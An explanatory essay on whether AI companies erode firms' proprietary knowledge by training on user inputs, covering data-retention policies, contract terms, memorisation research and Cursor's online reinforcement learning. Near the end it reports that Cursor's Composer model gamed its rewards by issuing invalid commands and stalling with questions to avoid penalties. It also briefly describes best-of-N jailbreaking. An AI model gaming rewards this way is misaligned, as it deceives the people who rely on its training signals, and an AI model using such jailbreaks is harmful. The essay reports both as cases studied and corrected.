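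Companies such as Mercor hire experts to train models directly through evaluation and feedback. The essay acknowledges that if this training could capture a firm's own fast-changing judgement, local experts would lose their advantage and its argument would fail. It replies that what a model learns in training is fixed at that point. This is a good argument that fast-changing knowledge will keep its value, at least until continual learning arrives, but it applies much less to an engineer whose main asset is thirty years of experience with bearings that haven't changed much.

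### Other ways for a model to acquire the same skill

The bearing expert is the best example for people who think expertise will lose value mostly for reasons other than user inputs. A model could learn her trade from several sources without any prompts from the manufacturer.

Developers first train models on public text such as bearing catalogues, engineering standards, textbooks, and years of forum arguments between mechanics. They can fill the gaps by hiring a retired reliability engineer to write difficult cases and mark the model's answers. Some of her know-how will have come from her work at the manufacturer, so private knowledge can reach a model through a person's job change as well as through user inputs.

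Developers can also generate training data. Software can simulate a gearbox with a cracked tooth and produce as many vibration readings as needed, each labelled with its true cause. A program can then score a model's diagnoses, so the model can practise on thousands of simulated faults. This practice could even produce methods that no expert has. It suits programming best, because tests can check code. No comparable test exists for a lawyer's advice on which clause to concede, and a simulated gearbox has only the faults that somebody thought to include.

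In *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025), chatbots flatten any advantage that comes from knowing the answers to more questions than someone else, but people in general gain because they make better decisions.

Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, gives a longer list of routes, including licensed collections, synthetic data, open-weight models, distillation, and letting a model look things up while it answers. He wants to persuade regulators that big technology companies' data does not shut out rivals, and he stresses that data can be valuable without being essential. He cites Stanford University's finding that on some benchmarks the gap between the leading closed and open-weight models shrank from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. He argues that the gap should have held steady or grown if incumbents' data were decisive.

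This evidence is weaker than it looks because Abbott's list includes distillation. A developer that catches up by training on a rival's outputs also picks up some of whatever the rival learned from its users, so its success doesn't prove that the user data was unnecessary. Abbott's manufacturing example also supports Levie. Abbott writes that the key inputs to an AI product for a factory may be the customer's own sensors, machines, manuals and maintenance records. If so, applying general skill still takes private data, wherever the skill comes from.

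If all these routes work, models could do without user inputs, but those inputs might still help them learn sooner. For example, a model that would have learned to diagnose the manufacturer's faults from manuals and simulations by 2029 might learn to do so from customers' corrections by 2027. The manufacturer's expertise would have lost its value anyway, but its inputs would have shortened its lead by two years.

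### Data moats before the chatbots

Some investors had concluded well before ChatGPT existed that private data gave weak protection. In *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Casado and Lauten (2019) doubted that data gives a company a self-reinforcing lead, an idea the firm had earlier promoted. In an ordinary business with high fixed costs, growth makes each unit cheaper. They argued that the reverse often happens with data, because each new piece of useful information costs more to find and adds less, since it overlaps with what the company already has. Data also goes stale, so a bigger collection takes more work to keep current.

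Their main example is a customer-service chatbot studied by Arun Chaganty of Eloquent Labs. Many customers ask where their package is, but most questions are worded in a way that comes up only once. After the company had collected about 40% of the queries, collecting more brought no advantage. That limit probably reflects the technology of the time, since a language model can answer a question that nobody has phrased that way before. But this makes the transcripts even less valuable to their owner, because they add less to a model that can already handle unusual questions without them.

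Casado and Lauten also describe an office-automation start-up with a handful of engineers that trained its system on synthetic data and beat two huge incumbents. The incumbents relied on records collected over decades, which turned out to be poorly suited to the problem. Casado and Lauten don't name the company, and as investors in start-ups they have reason to favour the story.

They allow for exceptions, such as the credit bureaus Equifax and Experian and the legal-data company LexisNexis. They think data protects a business best when there are few sources and those sources are reluctant to supply more than one buyer. Verisk's pool of insurance claims seems to meet these conditions. The manufacturer's failure records would meet them only if other firms couldn't assemble something similar, and the turbofan experiments with jointly trained models suggest that sometimes they could.

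If Casado and Lauten were right in 2019, a dataset that has lost value since then may have only continued an earlier decline. Anyone who blames learning from users has to show that values fell faster than they were already falling. The same reasoning also counts against the claim that AI companies capture the value, since a company that accumulates conversations might see diminishing returns too.

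### Where the three views part

The three views make different predictions about facts that researchers can check, at least in principle.

| Question | Learning from users erodes private knowledge | Private knowledge keeps or gains value | It loses value for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do AI companies keep and train on? | Enough business material to matter, by consent or through gaps in their promises | Perhaps a lot, but little that outsiders can use | It hardly matters: models improve as fast in fields where companies can't train on inputs |
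| What can a model learn from inputs? | Methods that work in other firms | General patterns, which were never the firm's main advantage | Little that manuals, hired experts or practice would not have taught it |
| Do AI companies with more users pull ahead? | Yes, if profits are to move to them and stay there | Not enough to do without the holders' data, so they pay for access | No, rivals with few users catch up |
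| What happens to the price of proprietary data? | It falls most where holders submit the data to systems that train on it | It rises, especially for fresh and exclusive records | It falls wherever public or synthetic data will do, however careful the holder was |
| What happens to pay for specialised skill? | It falls first where experts do most of their work through AI | It rises for people who know a particular firm, place or client | It falls first where public text is plentiful or a program can score the work |
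| Does refusing to allow training protect a firm? | Yes, for knowledge that no other user submits | The firm had little to lose | No |

Software offers some of the most data, but it is a poor test of the two accounts of lost value because both predict that programming skill should be among the first to get cheaper. Programmers put much of their work through AI systems, but those systems can also learn from a vast stock of public code and from tests that score the results. A trade whose members use AI heavily, publish little, and do work that no program can grade would be a better test. Industrial maintenance comes fairly close, though the manuals for its more common faults are public.

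## Which user inputs AI companies keep and train on

When one of the manufacturer's engineers pastes a month of alarm logs into a chatbot, the company that runs it can store the logs, let its staff read them, derive statistics from them, or train a model on them. These acts carry different risks, and AI companies make separate promises about them. A company may store prompts without training on them, though customers often assume that it does both.

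When a company stores chat logs, intruders and courts may gain access to them. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026). The people who review conversations for the company, who may be contractors, also see what users wrote. The company can compile statistics from the logs to learn what its customers use AI for, as OpenAI did in its research on business messages. Training on the logs is the main way an engineer's methods could reach rivals who use the same model.

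### Consumer accounts

Most big AI companies train on what people type into consumer chatbots. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford concluded that all six American developers they studied (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) appear to train on users' chats by default. They hand-coded 28 privacy policies, sub-policies and help pages, mostly as they stood in May 2025, using categories drawn largely from California's privacy law.

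The evidence is thinner for some companies than for others. Amazon's written policies didn't mention training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may keep and review users' content to improve its AI models. Other companies often write only that they "may" train on something, and King and colleagues treat this as "do" unless the company rules it out. That is a sensible assumption for a firm deciding what to paste into a chatbot, but it doesn't show that any particular chat was used for training.

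The companies also differed on uploaded files. Amazon, Google and OpenAI reserved the right to train on them, while Microsoft excluded their contents. If the engineer had uploaded the failure records to Microsoft's consumer chatbot, Microsoft would have left them out of training, but it could have trained on her typed correction, which may be worth more.

Anthropic used to be an exception. In an older policy page, *Data input controls and audit*, it promised not to train on consumer conversations unless it had flagged them for safety review or the user had given permission. On 28 August 2025 it announced that users would now choose whether to allow training, and gave existing users until 8 October to decide. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since Anthropic would train on chats unless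 the user switched the setting off.

Opting out of training has two exceptions. According to Anthropic's consumer terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, the company still trains on material a user gives feedback about, and uses chats flagged for safety review to improve its harm detection and safety research. If an engineer who has opted out clicks "thumbs down" and explains what the model got wrong about a bearing, Anthropic may therefore train on a correction she meant to keep private.

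GitHub made a similar change on 24 April 2026, when it began training on interaction data from Copilot's individual plans unless users opt out. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with outside AI developers. Neither GitHub nor Anthropic exempts users who pay for an individual plan. S&P Global's *Are we the data?* (2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms as of March 2026 and found that both companies train on user data by default.

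| Company and type of account | Trains by default? | Customer's choice | How long it stores inputs | Date of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Yes | Opt out | Usually 30 days, as S&P Global reads the terms; indefinitely, as King and colleagues do | March 2026; May 2025 |
| OpenAI, developer access | No | Opt in | Up to 30 days in logs kept to detect abuse; some saved material until the customer deletes it | November 2026 |
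| OpenAI, business contract | No | Opt in | Varies by product | 2025 |
| Anthropic, consumer | Yes | Opt out | Up to five years with training on, 30 days with it off | August 2025 |
| Anthropic, business and developer access | No | Opt in | At least 30 days by default for its strongest models | November 2026 |
| Google, consumer (Gemini) | Yes | Opt out, though the researchers found the route unclear | 18 months by default; three years for chats that reviewers have seen | May 2025 |
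| Microsoft, consumer (Copilot) | Yes | Opt out | For a limited period | May 2025 |
| GitHub Copilot, individual plans | Yes | Opt out | No period given in its notice | April 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot, Business and Enterprise | No | None needed | No period given in its notice | April 2026 |
| Meta, consumer | Yes | No clear way to opt out | As long as Meta considers necessary | May 2025 |

The time limits have exceptions. King and colleagues found that all six developers appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. They also found that the companies typically leave business customers' data out of training. Their study did not cover xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

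### Work material in personal accounts

Whether an AI company may train on an input depends more on the type of account than on the type of data. Even if the manufacturer has a business contract with Anthropic, the consumer terms apply when an engineer pastes the alarm logs into Claude through her own subscription, and Anthropic may train on the logs unless she has opted out. The same is true if she uses her personal account to write the plant's software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

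GitHub's rules are a little more protective because they exclude code in enterprise customers' repositories from training. But this exclusion doesn't protect a small firm without an enterprise account if one of its programmers works on the firm's private code with a personal Copilot plan and leaves training on.

Some employers have responded to the change. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bans personal Copilot plans for university code unless the user has turned training off and obtained written approval. The rule shows that the university took the risk seriously, but not how often its programmers had used personal accounts. How often this happens matters a great deal to the argument that learning from users erodes private knowledge. If employees often use personal accounts for work, AI companies can collect plenty of business know-how without breaking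 any promise to their business customers.

### What the business contracts rule out

A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bars the company from using customer content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer agrees. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". Both contracts define customer content as the customer's inputs and the model's outputs.

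Dinneen and Vagle point out that neither contract specifies what counts as improving a service or training a model. They list several activities that the contracts might not prevent. An AI company could turn customers' prompts into test questions for its next model. It could use them to improve routing, the process that decides which model answers a request. It could also use them to train classifiers, programs that sort text and can, for example, flag misuse. And it could keep de-identified summaries of what customers do.

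OpenAI's promise depends on the purpose of the work and Anthropic's on one particular act, so they leave different gaps. A plain reading of those two sentences alone might give the following answers.

| Possible use of the manufacturer's prompts | May OpenAI do it? | May Anthropic do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Train the next public model | No | No |
| Write test questions for the next model | Probably not, if testing is part of developing a service | Perhaps, because testing a model doesn't train it |
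| Improve routing | No, since this improves the service | Perhaps, unless the router is itself a trained model |
| Train a classifier that detects misuse | Unclear, if the classifier is only for internal use | No, if a classifier counts as a model |
| Keep de-identified summaries of customers' activity | Unclear, since a summary may not count as content | Unclear, for the same reason |

Other clauses narrow these gaps. Anthropic's terms treat customer content as confidential information, which the company may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. Writing a test for a future model is hard to describe as either of these. Even if a de-identified summary falls outside the definition of customer content, Anthropic must still use the customer's confidential inputs to produce it.

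Dinneen and Vagle recommend that contracts list the permitted uses and forbid everything else. OpenAI's agreement already comes close to this, allowing the company to use customer content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. The last purpose might well cover training a misuse classifier, but it would be hard to argue that it covers research into which products to build next.

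Usage data is less well protected than content. OpenAI's guide for developers defines "system data" as account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content, a category that includes analytics and usage statistics. A weekly count of how many plants ask about bearings could qualify. It would reveal quite a lot about whether a diagnostic product would sell, though little about how the manufacturer diagnoses a fault.

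The protection is also weaker for feedback on Anthropic's services, which the company may use without owing business customers anything. A correction that an engineer types into the conversation is an input, so the ban on training covers it. Anthropic has a much better argument for using the same correction if the engineer submits it through a feedback form. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers can also choose to let the company train on their data by switching on "Development Partner Mode".

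OpenAI's contract for US government buyers has stronger wording. OpenAI also agrees not to use content "to train any models" except for that customer's benefit, "or otherwise for commercial advantage". The last phrase would plausibly cover both test questions and product planning. A medium-sized manufacturer may struggle to get such terms. S&P Global reports a survey in which 40% of multinational organisations used contracts to limit what their vendors collect and train on, compared with 27% of local and national ones.

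### HubSpot and sharing without training

A company that is banned from training on a customer's data can still pass it to other customers through an ordinary database, unless another clause forbids this. HubSpot, which makes software for tracking customers and sales leads, ran into trouble over such a plan in July 2026.

On 1 July HubSpot published new terms for a feature called Contact Discovery. It planned to pool names, job titles, employers and work email addresses from customers' accounts, along with signs of whether each address still worked, and offer the results to other customers. PPC Land's *HubSpot kills Contact Discovery terms after customer backlash* (2026) reports that HubSpot would not pool notes, deals or call recordings. According to The Information, HubSpot would collect the data by default. CXM's *HubSpot’s Controversial New Customer Data Sharing Deal Didn’t Survive the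 Week* (2026) found that withdrawing involved three separate settings.

One of these settings controlled AI training and another controlled the sharing. Customers asked whether turning off the first would keep their contacts out of the pool, and PPC Land concludes that HubSpot's explanation had not made this clear. A salesperson's list of reachable buyers is valuable mainly because rivals don't have it, and HubSpot could have spread parts of that list to competitors without training a model on it.

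HubSpot withdrew the terms on 5 July, apologised, and promised that any future version would be opt-in. It had offered each contributor better data in return, much as Verisk does for insurers, but it tried to enrol customers by default, whereas insurers consented to Verisk's pool. HubSpot may have retreated quickly partly because it was in a weak position. Its shares had fallen 75% since early 2025 on fears that AI would hurt its business, and in The Information's view, business customers now have unusual leverage over traditional software firms.

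### The dispute over zero data retention

Customers who don't want to rely on a promise about training can ask the AI company not to keep their data at all, an arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI grants it to developers only after approval, and even then keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Some features also store data despite the arrangement. If the manufacturer uploaded its failure records to OpenAI's file store, or built its test of 200 old faults with OpenAI's evaluation tool, the material would stay on OpenAI's servers until the manufacturer deleted it.

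On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It would now keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, including those of customers who reached the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is for safety, because a system that discards each request after checking it would miss attacks that are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt until one works.

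Anthropic added that its staff could not read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in limited circumstances, such as when automated systems flagged possible harm, and a tamper-proof log would record each access. The company's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

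Thirty days was already a common retention period. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and *Claude Fable 5's 30-day retention*, a post on a developers' site, gives the same limit for the versions of OpenAI's models that Microsoft hosts. Customers were angry because they could no longer opt out. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes an adviser who described many companies' response as an "almost allergic reaction". The adviser spoke anonymously because his firm works closely with Anthropic.

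The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. A test question loses much of its value once a model has had a chance to learn the answer, and only Anthropic's promise not to train on the questions would have protected them.

In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. It also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt the same policy.

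OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) that it would keep zero data retention, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated software looks for suspicious patterns across related requests. In one version, the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure. In another, OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity but does not see the prompts.

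Anthropic then changed course and announced a similar arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, developed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans it, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. Until this system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention.

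In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default retention period for every Fable and Mythos model from version 5 to 5.2. Eligible customers could get temporary zero retention on the Fable models for internal business use, but Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw it. Anthropic was introducing the replacement system in phases. The trade site CX Today overstated the change in its headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

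In November, OpenAI's developer guide still offered zero retention to approved customers, but OpenAI had reserved the right to exclude particular models, with written notice to the customers affected. It would then keep their content in encrypted logs that people could not review unless the law required it. Where it considered this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI could instead keep content flagged by its classifiers and let staff read it. The two companies now differ mostly in their defaults. Anthropic stores customers' work with its strongest models unless they get permission to opt out, whereas OpenAI must notify approved customers before it starts storing theirs.

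Anthropic's retreat is mild evidence against Dinneen and Vagle's fear that dependent customers will have to accept whatever terms the leading AI companies set. These customers objected and got much of what they wanted within three months. But they included some of America's largest banks, and they had a strong competitor to turn to.

Nothing in the dispute shows that Anthropic wanted the data for training, and Anthropic says it did not. Still, customers need to trust the company less if it never stores their data. Some security experts who spoke to Forlini worry that AI companies could learn how customers operate, and improve future models, without training directly on their data. Moving the logs to the customer's cloud keeps them from Anthropic's employees, but Anthropic's scanning software must still read them there.

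### What outsiders can verify

AI companies disclose that they train on consumer chats. Outsiders who want to know whether the companies also train on business data have to compare their assurances with their contracts and any evidence that becomes public.

The broader of Anthropic's two assurances to business customers is that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". Its contract is weaker than "never", because Anthropic can change its standard terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. If Anthropic broke the terms, a customer would normally have to go to arbitration. As far as the law allows, the contract excludes claims for lost profits and caps damages at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. If a manufacturer paid $60,000 a year and lost $5 million in sales because its methods reached competitors, it could recover at most $60,000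 under that cap, though it could also seek an order to stop the misuse.

There is direct evidence for some of the four acts. The 2025 court order concerned chat logs that OpenAI held. King and colleagues recount that contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifying information, and that the reporters identified at least one person from the material. OpenAI's research on messages from businesses shows that the company derives statistics from them.

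Training on business inputs is much harder to detect. Dinneen and Vagle argue that customers could rarely identify a breach reliably, because only the AI company knows exactly what went into a model. An independent auditor with access to the training data could check, but neither of the two companies had published an independent audit of even their new retention systems' designs when they announced them.

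The manufacturer could run its own test by planting an invented fault code in its prompts and asking later models what the code means. A correct answer would be strong evidence that its data had leaked, though not necessarily through training. A wrong answer would prove little, since a model can learn how to diagnose a bearing from the prompts without memorising the code.

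## What a model can learn from what users submit

An invented fault code is hard for a model to learn from a customer's prompts. Nothing else in the training data makes the code more likely, so the model can reproduce it only by memorising it. The habit of checking the alignment before ordering a new bearing is easier to learn because it fits with much that the model has already learned about machines. Researchers use different experiments to test whether models memorise facts and whether they learn skills, and the results for facts are more reassuring to firms.

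### How researchers measure memorisation

One test for memorisation gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 word for word. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues note in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) that this is the most common method both in research and in developers' own reports.

A good model can sometimes complete a passage correctly without having memorised it, because it can guess how many ordinary sentences end. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on similar passages it had never seen. The model supplied the next ten tokens correctly for 7.5% of the training passages and about a quarter as often for the unseen ones, which it can only have guessed.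 Tests on short passages can therefore make memorisation look more common than it is.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, deal with guessing by measuring memorisation in bits. They compare the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. If the reference model gives a text x the probability q(x), and the tested model gives it p(x), the tested model has memorised roughly

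log₂( max(p(x), q(x)) / q(x) )

bits of the text. Suppose the reference model gives a line from the manufacturer's fault log one chance in a million, and the tested model gives it one in a thousand. The tested model has then memorised about 10 bits of that line. If both models give it the same probability, the tested model has memorised none of it, however well it completes the line.

A model can also retain traces of a text that nobody will ever get out of it. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books, a 50-token passage could count as memorised even if the model had only about one chance in 10²⁷ of producing it. At a billion attempts a second, producing it once would take around 30 billion years on average. They suggest calling a text extractable only if the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. Extractable text in this sense is the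 main concern for a manufacturer worried about disclosure.

### Why models seldom keep a fact they have seen once

Some of the best evidence comes from the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, because several open models were trained on them. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) collected 315,000 outputs from seven such models and searched them for real addresses. They recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. The recovery rate hardly changed up to about 13 occurrences, then climbed steeply. An address might recur that often because it was in an email signature, which people copied with every reply.

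Even successful searches produced mostly addresses that Makhlouf and colleagues could not match to the training data. In one set-up, a model generated an average of 1,632 different plausible addresses per run, of which they could match only 27. A competitor who tried to extract the manufacturer's supplier list from a model would have the same problem, and would have no copy of the list to check the results against.

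Addresses that occur often may differ from rare ones in other ways, so a controlled experiment helps isolate the effect of repetition. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) inserted the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers into the training data of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and varied the number of copies. When they gave the model the text that came before each secret, they recovered none of the secrets at one copy, 36% at five and 90% at ten. Training went through the data three times, so the model saw even a single copy three times. They recovered almost none from another small model, Gemma 3 1B, at ten copies, so a number that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

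How well a model memorises a passage also depends on how much other text it trains on. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text into which they had inserted passages between 1 and 256 times. Models memorised passages less well when the same number of copies appeared among 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. Larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a passage. When the researchers inserted the passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them, but passages from the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread over the whole run. One exposure usually isn't enough, but on some standard tests, models scored higher on questions they had seen only once.

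The effect of timing is bad for the manufacturer, because a developer that trains on conversations probably does much of it in post-training, which comes after pretraining and uses far less text. A model may therefore be more likely to retain a fact from a user's correction than the same fact from an obscure web page.

### What has come out of deployed models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover books from four commercial models. They extracted nearly the whole text of two copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% of the text or less. They had to work around some models' safeguards, and they mainly chose books that an open model had already memorised heavily. A famous novel also appears many times on the web, in full and in quotation, unlike a factory's fault log.

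Models reproduce much less of their training data in ordinary use than when prompted with part of it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, prompted three open models with everyday sentences and, separately, with the openings of documents from their training data. The models produced between 4 and 57 times as much near-verbatim text from the openings as from the everyday sentences. With no prompt, they often reproduced as much as they did from the openings, but most of it was software licences, code and templates that exist in many copies.

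Tests can also leak this way. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) mentions that OpenAI retracted SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions almost word for word.

All this suggests that a firm should worry most about information it sends repeatedly. Its software may put the same confidential instructions at the top of every request, or 500 employees may mention an unreleased product's name every week. Developers can remove duplicates before training, but exact copies are easier to find than one secret that appears in 500 different sentences.

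### One manual among fifteen trillion tokens

Models can store only a limited amount of factual information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and estimated how much they could store. The models held about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100. The wording could vary between exposures, and the models could answer questions about the facts, so they had done more than memorise sentences.

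Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the biographies with junk. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the models' capacity for facts they had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two. Developers could get a similar benefit by labelling their most valuable sources, which would help a model learn from a small amount of good material mixed with much more junk.

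Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in a similar experiment with random labels. The figure depends on the set-up, but even the highest estimate leaves little room for each document.

Suppose the manufacturer's manuals and playbooks come to 650,000 tokens, or roughly half a million words, and a developer adds them once to a training collection of 15 trillion tokens. Their share is

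650,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁸

or about four parts in a hundred million. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model that trained on a collection of this size. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, which is 0.002 bits for each training token. If it divided this capacity evenly, the manufacturer's half a million words would get about 1,250 bits, enough for one text message. A model with a trillion parameters would have room for about 20 kilobytes of them, still less than 1% of the text.

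Real models divide their capacity unevenly, which is why repetition matters so much. Morris and colleagues also found that once a collection exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorises less about individual texts and learns more of the patterns they share. The model probably wouldn't retain the manufacturer's part numbers, but the advice about belts and bearings would add a little to what it learned from thousands of other documents.

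### Rewriting a small collection until the model learns it

The calculation is no longer reassuring if a developer decides it wants the manual's contents. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the contents of a small collection of documents. A program lists the people, things and ideas in the documents, and a language model then writes many new passages about how they relate. For the manufacturer's manual, one passage might explain how a slack belt affects the dryer's bearings, and another might explain how the alignment procedure changes after a belt replacement.

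The experiment turned 1.3 million real tokens into 455 million synthetic ones. After training on them, a model answering questions without the documents achieved 80% of the accuracy gain it would have had from consulting them. Simply rephrasing the documents repeatedly soon stopped helping. At the same rate of expansion, the manufacturer's 650,000 tokens would become about 228 million.

Wei and colleagues found something similar when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on many paraphrases of invented biographies. At high levels of repetition, it recalled details from a person's name alone more accurately than a model trained on exact copies. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still uses the technique of expanding small collections to get knowledge into a model's weights.

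Rarity therefore protects a document from being absorbed by accident, but not much from a developer who singles it out. The developer has to select the document and pay for the rewriting, and the contract may forbid this. But an automated pipeline could do the selection by picking out unusually informative uploads from consumer accounts.

Users can also produce the variations without meaning to. If staff at 300 plants describe the same fault in their own words, a developer gets 300 versions without having to generate them. A secret that one engineer mentions once appears in only one version. Secrets at large firms fall between these cases, because a few thousand employees can restate a secret often enough for a model to learn it, even if nobody outside the company has ever typed it.

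### How a correction becomes training data

Suppose an engineer tells an assistant that a bearing is running hot, and the assistant recommends replacing it. She replies that the bearing is only the symptom and tells the assistant to check the alignment first. The assistant then gives a better answer. A developer with permission to use the conversation could learn from it.

1. Find the correction. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 messages that people had sent after receiving an answer. About 82% contained no explicit feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves around 1% for praise.
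2. Check that it is right. Users make mistakes, and some complain because a model has correctly refused a request.
3. Turn it into an example. The developer keeps the engineer's original question, marks the first answer as rejected and the improved answer as preferred, and leaves out her correction. The model then has to learn to suggest the alignment check without her help.
4. Adjust the weights so that the preferred answer becomes more likely compared with the rejected one.

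The developer could instead turn her reaction into a reward, a number rating the answer. It could also use thousands of reactions to train a second model to predict these rewards, then use that model to score new answers, as *WildReward* does.

A reward carries much less information than a pair of answers. The preferred answer in a pair contains the alignment check, so the model can copy it. A low score indicates only that the first answer was poor, so the model has to produce the alignment check itself before training can reinforce it. Nadella's fear that firms leak know-how "correction by correction" is therefore more convincing for written corrections than for thumbs-down clicks.

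Developers want bad examples as well as good ones. When GitHub trained a model to suggest edits to code, it found that good examples could not explicitly teach the model what makes a suggestion bad. It solved this problem with an automatic grader, without relying on users' judgments. A developer that can build a good grader has less need for customers' corrections.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) tested training on real conversations, using both users' feedback in their own words and their conversation histories. The trained models did better than strong alternatives in evaluations for individual users, and the feedback also improved performance on reasoning tasks. The engineer's knowledge would lose value if the assistant helped her competitors, but an assistant that suits her better doesn't necessarily help them.

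A model trained on a handful of one user's examples may not become more useful to anyone else. When Wei and colleagues put test questions into the training data, their models got better at those questions but mostly no better at other questions from the same tests, and on one test they got worse. The models were fairly small, and the questions went into pretraining rather than post-training. Still, the result suggests that if the manufacturer's 200 old faults ended up in the training data, the next model might answer those 200 correctly without being any better at diagnosing other faults.

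### What Cursor learned from programmers

The clearest commercial example comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day.

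In their simplified account, the model earns a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that maximises its reward will therefore make a suggestion only when it estimates that p is above 25%. The training method works best on people's reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day. Each cycle of releasing a version and collecting reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours.

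The signal is easy to collect but crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. It would therefore record a rejection if the programmer had only stopped to answer the phone.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit seems to have come from leaving out suggestions programmers would have rejected. That made the product less annoying, but it is weak evidence that the model absorbed programmers' expertise.

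In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they had since applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the result. It can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

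These improvements are real but small for the amount of data used, and the experiment doesn't separate users' knowledge from their preferences. Jackson and colleagues say that the rewards are noisy and that progress requires large batches. One firm's corrections would have very little effect in such a batch unless they agreed with everyone else's.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor was discarding cases with invalid commands, so Composer began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. It could do so fairly quickly because programmers soon find out whether code works.

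The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If it kept these versions separate, a firm could benefit from its own corrections without sharing them.

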